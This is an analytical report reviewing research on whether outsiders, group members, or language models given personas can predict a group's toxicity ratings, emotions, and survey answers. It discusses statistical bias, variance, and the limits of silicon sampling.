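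An earlier study found that raters from outside a group were more lenient. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project from January 2024 in which people tried to make a language model break safety rules. Some tried to get it to produce hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule.

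Weidinger and colleagues write that raters from the targeted group flagged 45 per cent of these dialogues and outsiders 30 per cent, but a table in the same paper gives 39 per cent for outsiders. The table also gives separate results for the two rules. Raters from the targeted group flagged 50 per cent for hate speech and 44 per cent for stereotypes, while outsiders flagged 41 per cent for each, which can't average to 39 or 30. The real gap was probably nearer 5 points than 15, and only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant.

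The raters' written reasons suggest that members and outsiders applied partly different standards. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to flag a dialogue because the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to clear one because the model added a disclaimer. Two sets of raters could therefore flag the same share of dialogues but disagree about which ones to flag.

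*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) used about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 raters to compare raters who shared a characteristic with the target of a post, such as religion or age group, with raters who didn't. The two sets of raters differed significantly in 16 of 29 comparisons, by a fairly lenient test. Those who shared the characteristic saw more hate in ten of the 16 and less in six. Most of the differences were mild, but they were large for a few groups, including transgender people.

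Some raters are also stricter than others, regardless of which group a post targets. In the same data, teenagers and young adults generally flagged less hate than other raters, while middle-aged and older people flagged more. A developer who replaced young raters with older ones would get more posts labelled hateful, but that wouldn't mean the new raters understood the targeted groups better.

### Reading a stranger's emotions

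Emotion labels have a clearer standard than toxicity labels, because the person who wrote a post can say what they felt, while even members of the target group disagree about what is toxic. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 American authors, who labelled their own posts using 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

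Raters who shared the author's age, gender and race did only slightly better than those who did not. Li and colleagues scored raters with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the rater's chosen emotions that the author had also chosen with the share of the author's emotions that the rater found. The average was 0.30 for similar raters and 0.28 for dissimilar ones. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low. In one post, the author introduced a pet dove, added a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Being the same age, gender and race as the author would not help a rater much in guessing those labels.

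Majority votes make the gap look much larger. The median F1 was 0.29 for majority verdicts from similar raters and zero for those from dissimilar raters. An emotion counts only if at least two of the three raters pick it from 28 options, so three people who each notice a different part of what the author felt can produce an empty verdict. Even an excellent rater could not have scored 1, because the authors' own labels were imperfect. Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked careless, since nobody else could say what the author had really felt.

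### One label on another group's behalf

Vicarious annotation requires raters to state clearly what another group would think, which none of the raters above had to do. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 that mentioned abortion. Raters said how offensive they found each comment and answered questions such as "How offensive do you think Republicans will find this comment?" about the political groups they didn't belong to.

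In a pilot, 66 per cent of the raters who signed up were Democrats, 23 per cent were Republicans and 11 per cent were independents, so a developer who accepted everyone would have collected mostly Democrats' opinions. For the main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues set quotas and recruited 753 raters, roughly a third from each group.

They concluded that Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups and were also the group that others predicted worst. Democrats and independents predicted each other reasonably well. They also agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other pair of groups agreed about the third, but they were often wrong. A developer who checks labels by measuring agreement between raters would have taken this agreement as a sign that the labels were accurate.

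In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with other measures and reached a different conclusion about the parties. The figures below can be read like Krippendorff's alpha. The third column compares the predictions with the target group's own ratings, and the last shows agreement within the target group.

| Predictors | Target group | Agreement with target group's own ratings | Agreement within target group |
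|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.17 | 0.21 |

On this measure, independents best predicted both parties, and Democrats, not Republicans, were the most isolated. The data are the same, so the ranking of the two parties seems to depend on the measure. Few of the differences were large enough to rule out chance, so neither ranking is a sound basis for hiring raters. The independents' advantage is more plausible. Pandita and colleagues suggest that a developer with a small budget could hire somewhat more independents, but warn that outsiders may miss coded insults aimed at small groups.

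In the last column, independents' predictions matched Republicans' ratings at least as well as one Republican's ratings matched another's. Republicans disagreed so much about these comments that no single label could match many of their ratings, so this result doesn't mean that independents understand Republicans well. As with the four draft replies to a customer's complaint, comparing individual labels is a poor test of how well a proxy knows the group as a whole.

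A single label also does not show how divided the group is. If a rater knows that one comment would offend 55 per cent of Republicans and another would offend 95 per cent, the rater can only mark both as offensive.

### Predicting a percentage

Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, asked for the percentage instead. They chose 120 online comments, half attacking women and half attacking men, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high parts of a toxicity scale.

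They first measured how toxic women and men themselves found the comments. In the United States, 274 women and 272 men recruited through the website Prolific each rated 24 of the comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Each comment got about 54 ratings from each sex. A comment's female toxicity rate was the share of its female raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and its male rate was the same share among its male raters.

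Another 258 people then predicted these rates. Some answered a question about one sex, such as "What percentage of females will rate this text as toxic or very toxic?" Others answered it about both sexes side by side. They picked a ten-point range, then set an exact figure with a slider. Duan and colleagues compared estimating each rate by averaging a few predictions with estimating it from the share of a few direct raters who found the comment toxic. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size to calculate the bias, variance and mean squared error.

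Direct ratings were better at every budget if a prediction cost the same as a direct rating. Predictions varied less from person to person, because a predictor can answer 70 per cent while a direct rater effectively answers 0 or 100. But predictions were much more biased, too low for comments that most people found toxic and too high for the others. Predictors were less biased about their own sex. Amin and colleagues, who later gave the same comments to language models, report that human predictors underestimated toxicity overall and that women made especially large errors about men.

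Duan and colleagues then assumed that a rating from the target group cost ten times as much as a prediction from an outsider. On a budget that would buy one direct rating or ten outsiders' predictions, the predictions were more accurate. As the budget grew, direct ratings soon became more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of women find a comment toxic, and that men's predictions of this figure average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

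| Estimate | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man's prediction | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Average of ten men's predictions | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| One woman's rating | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Average of two women's ratings | 0 | 800 | 800 |

One woman's rating is more accurate than one man's prediction but less accurate than the average of ten men's predictions. The average of two women's ratings is more accurate than the average of any number of men's predictions, because averaging more men never brings the error below 900.

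The comparison slightly favors each method in a different way. Direct raters came from the same pool of people whose answers defined the true rate, so their bias was zero by construction. Predictors earned more ($1.60 per session, against $1.20 for direct raters), but the equal-cost comparison did not account for this. The tenfold price was also hypothetical, since Prolific has plenty of both women and men. A developer might pay that much for ratings from a small or hard-to-reach group, but outsiders probably know less about such a group than men know about women, so their bias could be larger.

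People's predictions were less biased when they estimated women's and men's answers at once, which made the predictions competitive over a wider range of budgets. Perhaps the second question reminded people that the two groups might differ. Duan and colleagues don't report whether it also helped people identify the comments women and men disagreed about. In earlier studies, people often exaggerated the difference between two groups even when they knew its direction, and asking about both groups at once could encourage this exaggeration.

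### Correcting each rater's bias

If two women's ratings can beat any number of men's predictions, those ratings might also be used to correct the predictions. Duan and colleagues adapted a standard statistical method, expectation-maximisation, which estimates two unknowns by turns, using its latest guess at each to improve the other. Here the unknowns are each comment's true rate, f, and each predictor's bias, b. The method treats a man's prediction, p, as the true rate plus his own bias plus random error:

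p = f + b + random error.

To estimate women's answers from men's predictions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with a rough estimate of f for every comment.
2. For each man, average the gap between his predictions and the current estimates, p − f. This is his estimated bias. He gets one figure for comments with an estimated rate of at least 50 per cent and another for the rest, because people tend to guess too low on the first kind and too high on the second.
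3. Subtract each man's bias from his predictions, then average the corrected predictions for each comment. This gives a new estimate of f.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. At one chosen round, mix in the women's own ratings: new f = α × (share of the women who rated the comment toxic) + (1 − α) × old f. The weight α is between 0 and 1.
5. Run a set number of further rounds and stop.

Without step 4, the algorithm can detect that one man guesses lower than the others, but not that they all guess too low. If every man's predictions are 30 points below the truth, their average is too, so each man's bias relative to that average is zero.

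The algorithm can correct for this with only one woman's rating per comment because it estimates a man's bias over many comments. A simplified example leaves out the two separate biases and gives the women's ratings full weight. Suppose a man's predictions for ten comments average 50 per cent, one woman rates each comment, and eight of the ten ratings are "toxic". His estimated bias is 50 − 80 = −30, so the algorithm adds 30 points to each of his predictions. If the true rate is 80 per cent for every comment, a single woman's rating, which can only be 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 40 points, but the average of ten ratings has a standard deviation of about 13.

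Duan and colleagues tested the algorithm with one, two or three direct ratings from the target group per comment, assuming that a direct rating cost five or ten times as much as a prediction. When the budget allowed for some direct ratings, adding them to the men's or women's predictions almost always improved accuracy. On small budgets, this combination was also more accurate than direct ratings alone, which were usually best on large budgets. When direct ratings were more expensive, the combination remained more accurate up to a larger budget.

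This is the best evidence that outsiders can help label data for another group, but the method is harder to use than it sounds. A developer has to choose the value of α, the round in which to add the direct ratings, and the round in which to stop. Duan and colleagues chose these by trying many combinations and checking the results, which a developer could do only with some comments whose true rates were already known. A single unusual rating can also push a comment's estimate across the 50 per cent line, which makes the algorithm apply the wrong bias. And every comment still needs at least one direct rating, so the method only reduces the number of women a developer has to ask.

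The experiment covered only two groups, men and women, in one country and on one task. People labeled 120 comments using a written definition of toxicity and were told to count a comment as toxic if it contained any of the listed kinds of abuse. A man who applied those instructions himself would have a fair idea of how women would answer. He would have less information if he had to predict which of two jokes women find funnier.

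### Preferences between model outputs

There is much less evidence for tasks in which raters compare model outputs. A few recent studies report whether different groups prefer different outputs, which at least indicates whether an outsider's own choice could substitute for a member's.

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compared a model's original answers to provocative prompts with versions altered to reduce harm. Most people preferred the altered versions, but people whose first language was South Asian were about 50 per cent less likely to do so than native English speakers, and people whose first language was Latin-based were about 30 per cent less likely. People with no experience of annotation were also about 30 per cent less likely to prefer the altered versions than those with experience, so a professional rater might differ from an ordinary user of the same background.

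These percentages come from odds ratios, so they sound larger than the differences in the share of each group that preferred an answer. If 80 per cent of native English speakers preferred the altered answer, their odds of preferring it would be 4 to 1. Half those odds for South Asian speakers would be 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. In that case, native speakers' ratings would correctly identify the answer most South Asian speakers preferred, but would overestimate the share who preferred it by 13 percentage points.

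Other studies found little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of many everyday scenarios, making about 23,000 judgements in all. People in different demographic groups chose actions that expressed a given trait about equally often. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a much smaller study that compared a model's original outputs with those of a version trained on people's preferences. Some participants with mobility problems preferred the trained version more often, but no single demographic characteristic explained which version participants preferred. The two participants with no clear preference had both joined after the workshops that set the criteria.

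Groups with similar averages can still want different things. In the example of the four draft replies, groups A and B both approve of 50 per cent of replies on average, but they differ by 10 points on every reply. A study that reported only each group's average would show no difference between them.

None of these studies asked people to predict another group's choices. A direct test, following Duan and colleagues' design, would show outsiders two answers, ask what percentage of the target group would prefer the first, and compare their estimates with the choices of 50 or more members of that group. The test would need some pairs on which the groups disagree. Otherwise, outsiders could do well just by reporting which answer they liked better themselves.

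## Do language models given a persona reproduce a group's survey answers?

Language models given personas can roughly estimate a well-surveyed population's average answers. They are much worse at predicting what one person will say, how groups differ, and how varied opinion is within a group. Simple statistics calculated from real survey answers usually do better, but a decision-maker who turns to a language model often has no such answers.

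### How a silicon sample is made

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model gives under many personas. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built theirs from the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in each country.

1. They drew 500 respondents from each of 28 countries, 14,000 in all.
2. They turned each respondent's own answers into a profile of 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature.
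3. They told a model to role-play someone with those attributes, gave it one question with a list of possible answers, and told it to return only its choice. They did this for 15 questions, and the model never saw its earlier answers.
4. A program turned each choice into the survey's numeric code, ready for comparison with the real respondent's answer.

A researcher who wants to estimate a whole population's opinion also has to weight the answers. If young people make up 10 per cent of the profiles but 20 per cent of the population, each young persona's answer should count twice.

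These simulations are cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times each. This cost about $600 when they split the questions over several prompts and about $300 when they put all the questions in one prompt. The single prompt also gave answers at least as close to the real ones, although most of the 75 preprints they reviewed had used the slower method of splitting the questions.

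Giving language models personas to predict survey answers became popular in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) and had it predict how each had voted for president. According to the online research notes *AI-generated survey data*, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 across three elections. But the backstories included party and ideology, which are almost enough to predict a vote on their own. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with Americans' on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The answers of models trained on human feedback were closest to those of wealthy, educated and liberal Americans. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer using personas from the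 2016 and 2020 ANES. Its answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt, and newer models still have both problems.

### Averages

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, they gave the models about 100 real people's profiles. In one version, the models predicted each person's answer. In the other, they gave the probability that the person would choose each answer.

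Asking for probabilities produced much better averages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers fell from 0.082 to 0.017, where 0 is a perfect match. The other three models also improved on both surveys. Chen and colleagues describe scores as low as 0.017 as essentially the human distribution, but this overstates the match. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a model that estimated 65 per cent "yes" would score 0.017, and one that estimated 82 per cent would score about 0.08.

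Suchecki and Florès, who made the models pick one answer each time, also found large errors in the averages. On a typical question, the average simulated answer was about half a standard deviation from the real average for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Compared with the people they were based on, the personas were more interested in politics, felt more responsible for climate change, and were less religious and less keen on obedience in children. The two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, so adding personas or combining the two models would not remove most of the error.

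Free text may work better than a forced choice. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model writes a sentence or two about a product and software matches the text to a point on a rating scale. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products by how much people wanted to buy them, with about 90 per cent of the reliability people achieve when asked twice. Like asking for probabilities, this method doesn't require the model to choose a single option for each persona.

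Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated surveys estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

### One person at a time

Chen and colleagues also compared how well the models and simple baselines predicted individuals' answers. The main baseline was a lookup table, which finds real people with the same characteristics and returns their most common answer. The table below gives the share of exactly correct predictions when the models had to choose one answer.

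| Predictor | American attitudes (GSS) | Values in 63 countries (WVS) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

On the American questions, the best models tied with the lookup table and with a random forest (58.3 per cent), but a logistic regression beat them all with 62.2 per cent. On the WVS, every model did far worse than the lookup table. Exact matches are hard on the ten-point scale that many WVS questions use, but the models' average error was also larger, at 1.83 points or more against 1.74 for the lookup table.

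A lookup table needs thousands of real answers to the same question. These results are therefore a good reason to use existing survey data instead of a model, but they don't show how much a model helps when there are no such data.

A richer profile might help. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park and colleagues, first released in 2024 and since revised), each agent is a language model given a real American's account of themselves, from a two-hour interview or from survey answers. The agents answered GSS and personality-test questions that were not in their prompts. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports that the agents matched people's answers 82 to 86 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of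 their answers, an agent that did 85 per cent as well would get 68 per cent right. Agents built from interviews were more accurate than agents given only demographics, and the self-reports narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups.

Other evidence suggests that giving a model more information about a person improves its predictions only slightly. Suchecki and Florès summarise a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues (2026), who built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.20. Twins with the full set of answers scored 0.748 for accuracy, and twins with only demographics scored 0.746. But middling answers score well on this measure, so twins could easily get better at telling people apart without scoring higher.

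Park's agents probably also had an easier task, because someone who talks about their life for two hours is likely to touch on family, work, religion and politics, which the GSS also asks about. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment predicted their partners better only on the questions they had discussed, and something similar may be true of these agents. Interviewing each person for two hours also removes most of the savings from using a model. The interviews could still be worthwhile for someone who wants to ask the same people many later questions, but not for someone who can't reach the group.

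### Too alike within groups, too different between them

A model that makes the members of a group too alike can either hide or exaggerate differences between groups. In the example of the four draft replies to a customer's complaint, the approval rates are 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent in group A and 70, 70, 30 and 30 per cent in group B. If a model gives every member of a group the majority's answer, the rates become 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent in both groups, and the differences between them disappear. But if 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another approve of something, the same model turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one.

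Suchecki and Florès found a similar but less extreme pattern in models. They used regression to predict answers from the profile's 31 attributes, which explained 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers, but 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. They call this over-determination. Personas with the same profile nearly always agree, even though real people who share a profile often don't.

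A simple regression estimated the typical answer for each profile from other people's answers. Gemini's simulated answers correlated with that estimate at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, but their correlations with the actual person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. The regression's estimates correlated with the actual answers at 0.44, so they predicted individuals' answers much better than either model did.

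The most extreme case was the question about interest in politics. Gemini chose "quite interested" for 80 per cent of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of real respondents. One in five real respondents said they were not at all interested, but the models chose that option in only about one in a thousand answers.

Running the same persona several times doesn't restore the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès repeated the questions, GPT-5-mini's answers for the same persona had only 12 per cent of the variance that the profile left unexplained among real people.

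The models also relied heavily on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. On a question about feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62 per cent of the variation the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25 per cent in people's. People's answers depended more on country. The prompt's layout may have added to this, since the personal values always came last, just before the question.

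When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform. The share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 per cent. A reader couldn't tell from the output that the model now had less information.

Chen and colleagues give more striking examples of exaggeration. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories. A company that relied on the simulation would conclude that trust in banks depends heavily on politics.

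That example is far from typical, since the models' median excess across the American questions was only about 3 to 10 percentage points. Part of this excess may come from the method, because Chen and colleagues used the full survey for real people but only about 100 personas per question for the models. If 100 personas in seven political categories answered at random, politics would still seem to explain about 6 per cent of the variation. The comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because they used about 90 personas per question for up to 63 countries. Small samples can't explain the result for banks, however. Suchecki and Florès's study doesn't have this problem, because it used the same 14,000 profiles for people and models.

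Other studies had similar results. In *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigration, and found that the models' answers severely underrepresented minority opinions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, finds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

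Larger models don't seem to fix this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Sonnet usually exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did. The training that makes models helpful may be part of the cause. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues in which base models, which have only learned to predict text, matched Pew's real answer distributions more closely than versions with further training.

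### Combinations of answers

Kumagae and Kaneko tested whether simulated people resemble real ones across a whole questionnaire. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey, and six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Within each demographic group, they compared 100 real respondents with 100 simulated ones.

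For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how poorly the simulation matches the people it covers least well, and divided it by the same figure calculated among the real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be, and higher scores are worse.

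| Source of the simulated people | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The third row shows a very crude method. It gets the percentages right on each question but ignores every connection between questions, so it can produce a respondent who is both devout and an atheist. All six language models did worse than this method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the statistical methods used the answers of the same people they had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko treat the statistical methods' scores as reference points.

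Some models, such as Llama, simulated mostly typical respondents and missed unusual ones. Others, such as GPT-5.4 nano on the ANES, also simulated people unlike anyone in the survey. Correcting the percentages on every question brought all six models' scores below the third row but not below the second. Larger models, more reasoning and a full record of the persona's earlier answers helped in some cases, but never enough to match the second row. Even with 10,000 simulated people per group, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the WVS.

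Suchecki and Florès found that real people's answers to their 15 questions varied in roughly ten independent ways, compared with about five for the models' answers. A market researcher who used simulated respondents to look for unexpected types of customer would therefore tend to find the types the model already associates with each profile.

### Wording and memory

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's predictions. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10 per cent of the Claude models' predictions changed on the American questions. On the WVS, 14 per cent of Sonnet's predictions and 23 per cent of Haiku's changed. Running an identical American prompt twice changed only 1 to 3 per cent. Rewriting the profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9 per cent. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18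 models with a large American election survey and also reports that results were severely sensitive to wording and poor for subgroups.

Wang used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, then compared the countries' average answers with the real ones. On 11 of 42 questions, Qwen tended to rank the countries backwards. The worst result was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the simulated and real averages correlated at −0.82.

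Most of the fault lay in the prompt, and Qwen had not confused tolerant countries with intolerant ones. On ten of the 11 questions, low numbers meant more of whatever the question asked about, but the prompt gave only a range of numbers without explaining them. Naming the country made the rankings worse on questions of this kind. When Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words in a further experiment, naming the country made the rankings better on eight out of ten. A researcher who saw only the first result might have blamed the model's ignorance or prejudice.

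Models may also remember published survey results, which would make them look better on old questions than on new ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on congressional vote. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, and they compare two good results with the worst of the others. Party affiliation also predicts Trump approval and congressional vote very well, so the model could have done well on these questions without remembering any polls.

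Still, models may remember the results of any well-known survey used to test them. Chen and colleagues limited the GSS to data from 2016 onwards for this reason, but many of its questions are decades old, and much has been written about how Americans answer them. The models' roughly correct averages on the GSS are therefore probably a best case, and a company that wants opinions on an unreleased product would likely get larger errors.

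### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models may predict the results of experiments better than they predict answers to opinion surveys. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to one random group and nothing to another. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. If a model overestimates both averages by 15 points, the errors cancel and the predicted effect is still right. Random assignment also makes the two groups similar, so the model's stereotypes about age or politics should affect its predictions for both about equally.

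*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) found that GPT-4 could predict the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. This is a broad test, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

As Wang notes, Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed predictions by correlation, so the predicted effects could still have been the wrong size. They could easily be too big if a model's answers vary too little among personas with the same profile. If a message moves support among people with a certain profile from 45 to 55 per cent, a model that gives every persona the most common answer would predict a change from 0 to 100 per cent. A campaign could still use such predictions to choose the best of several messages, but a government deciding whether a message is worth its cost would need to know the size of the effect.

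Models also seem unable to predict who will respond to a message. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2026 study by S. Wang and colleagues in which digital twins reproduced average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average.

### Populations the models know less about

In Wang's European data, Qwen predicted differences between countries at least as well from the country's name alone as from longer personas. When the personas gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between Qwen's country averages and the real ones was −0.03, which is unsurprising because the prompts didn't include where anyone lived. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, and a full profile of 20 characteristics gave 0.44.

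The detail in the other personas therefore did not improve the ranking of countries. Wang concludes that the model applies one assumption to everyone from a country and doesn't revise it when given more detail about the person. The results for individuals support this. Within a country, the simulated answers correlated with real people's answers at 0.03 or less, while predictions from a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21.

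Wang also tested a baseline that uses no language model and predicts a country's average from the averages of other countries in its region. It ranked the countries slightly better than Qwen did with full profiles (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.44), although the gap between the baseline and Qwen given only the country's name was small enough to be chance. The baseline was much better at estimating the averages themselves, with a typical error of about 6 per cent of the scale, compared with 18 per cent for Qwen, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Someone who has survey data for the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary and needs to know what Slovaks think would probably do better to average those data than to ask Qwen.

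When Wang pooled all the countries and questions, Qwen's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.82, but most of that correlation comes from differences between questions, including the lengths of their scales. Wang's models are small and no longer new, but the much stronger models in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms were also poor at telling countries apart.

Singapore is a somewhat harder test than Europe, because a great deal of text describes European countries and their opinions. Lam and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 there on 27 WVS questions about immigration and which behaviours are justifiable. It estimated the average answers moderately well but again understated how much people disagree. They also mapped the answers, placing two close together if the same people tend to give both. The maps from simulated and real Singaporeans bore little resemblance, so the model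 did not reproduce which opinions Singaporeans tend to hold together.

Accuracy also varied between groups within Singapore. Lam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Simulated answers could therefore be acceptable on average for the country but badly wrong for a minority.

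It is hard to establish whether models do worse on populations with less coverage in their training data. Wang cites several studies that found better results for Western, English-speaking or richer countries, but saw no clear geographic pattern in the size of errors within Europe. Chen and colleagues' models did much worse on the WVS than on American questions, but the WVS questions also had longer scales. F. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Suchecki and Florès summarise, matched simulated answers to 67,201 real people in 74 countries. Models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups, such as old and young, but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

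The tests were possible only because all of these countries have good surveys. A silicon sample would be most tempting for a language community with few written records and no polling, which would also be the hardest to simulate. But researchers can't tell how well the simulation works there until they have surveyed some of its members.

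## Can language models predict a group's ratings better than people can?

Language models can estimate what share of a group would call a comment toxic more accurately than one person can. Their estimates are about as accurate as those based on three to five ratings from the group. They are much less reliable at predicting how one group differs from another, and a model told to answer as a member of a group often does worse than the same model given no persona. Most of the evidence on both models and people concerns offensive text in English.

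### Where a prediction's error comes from

Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for models, based on an error formula. In the formula, k proxies, either people or runs of a model, each predict the share of a group that will find a comment toxic. Each prediction is the true share, plus the average bias μ for that kind of proxy, plus an individual error with variance V. The individual errors may have a correlation γ with one another, perhaps because the proxies all read the same news.

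Averaging the k predictions leaves the bias unchanged. The variance of the average is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Adding the squared bias gives

mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Only the last part shrinks as k grows. In the earlier example, men's predictions of women's answers were 30 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, μ² and V are then both 0.09, and the average of ten independent predictions has an error of 0.099. If the men's individual errors correlate at 0.2, the average has an error of 0.09 + 0.018 + 0.007 = 0.115, and adding more men's predictions cannot bring it below 0.108.

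A randomly chosen group member's answer is an unbiased estimate of the group's average rating, but a noisy one because it can only be 0 or 1. If 60 per cent of women find a comment toxic, a randomly chosen woman's answer is off by 0.4 with probability 0.6 and by 0.6 with probability 0.4, so its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has an expected squared error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05. Averaging five women's answers reduces their error to 0.24 / 5 = 0.048, so the model is about as accurate as that average.

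How many answers the model is worth depends on how divided the group is. The table assumes that the model's error stays at 0.05.

| Share who find the comment toxic | Error of one direct answer | Direct answers needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | about 5 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 3 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 |

A model therefore saves the most work on comments that split the group. Where nearly everyone agrees, asking one person is just as good.

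### Why a model's bias might be smaller

Amin and colleagues distinguish bias that comes from who the predictor has in mind from bias that comes from how the predictor turns that impression into a number. In their example, an older person predicting how Generation Z would judge the slang word "slay" may think only of the few young people they know, and may also read the word as violent when young people would not.

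The two parts are added before squaring, so when they have the same sign, they increase the squared bias by more than they would separately. If each is −0.1, the squared bias is 0.04 rather than 0.02. If one is −0.1 and the other is +0.1, they cancel out. Amin and colleagues argue that people's two biases tend to point the same way because both come from the predictor's own identity. A model's two biases come from different stages of training, so they are less likely to point the same way.

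This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the two parts separately. The human results support it only partly, because errors rose much less when men predicted women's ratings than when women predicted men's.

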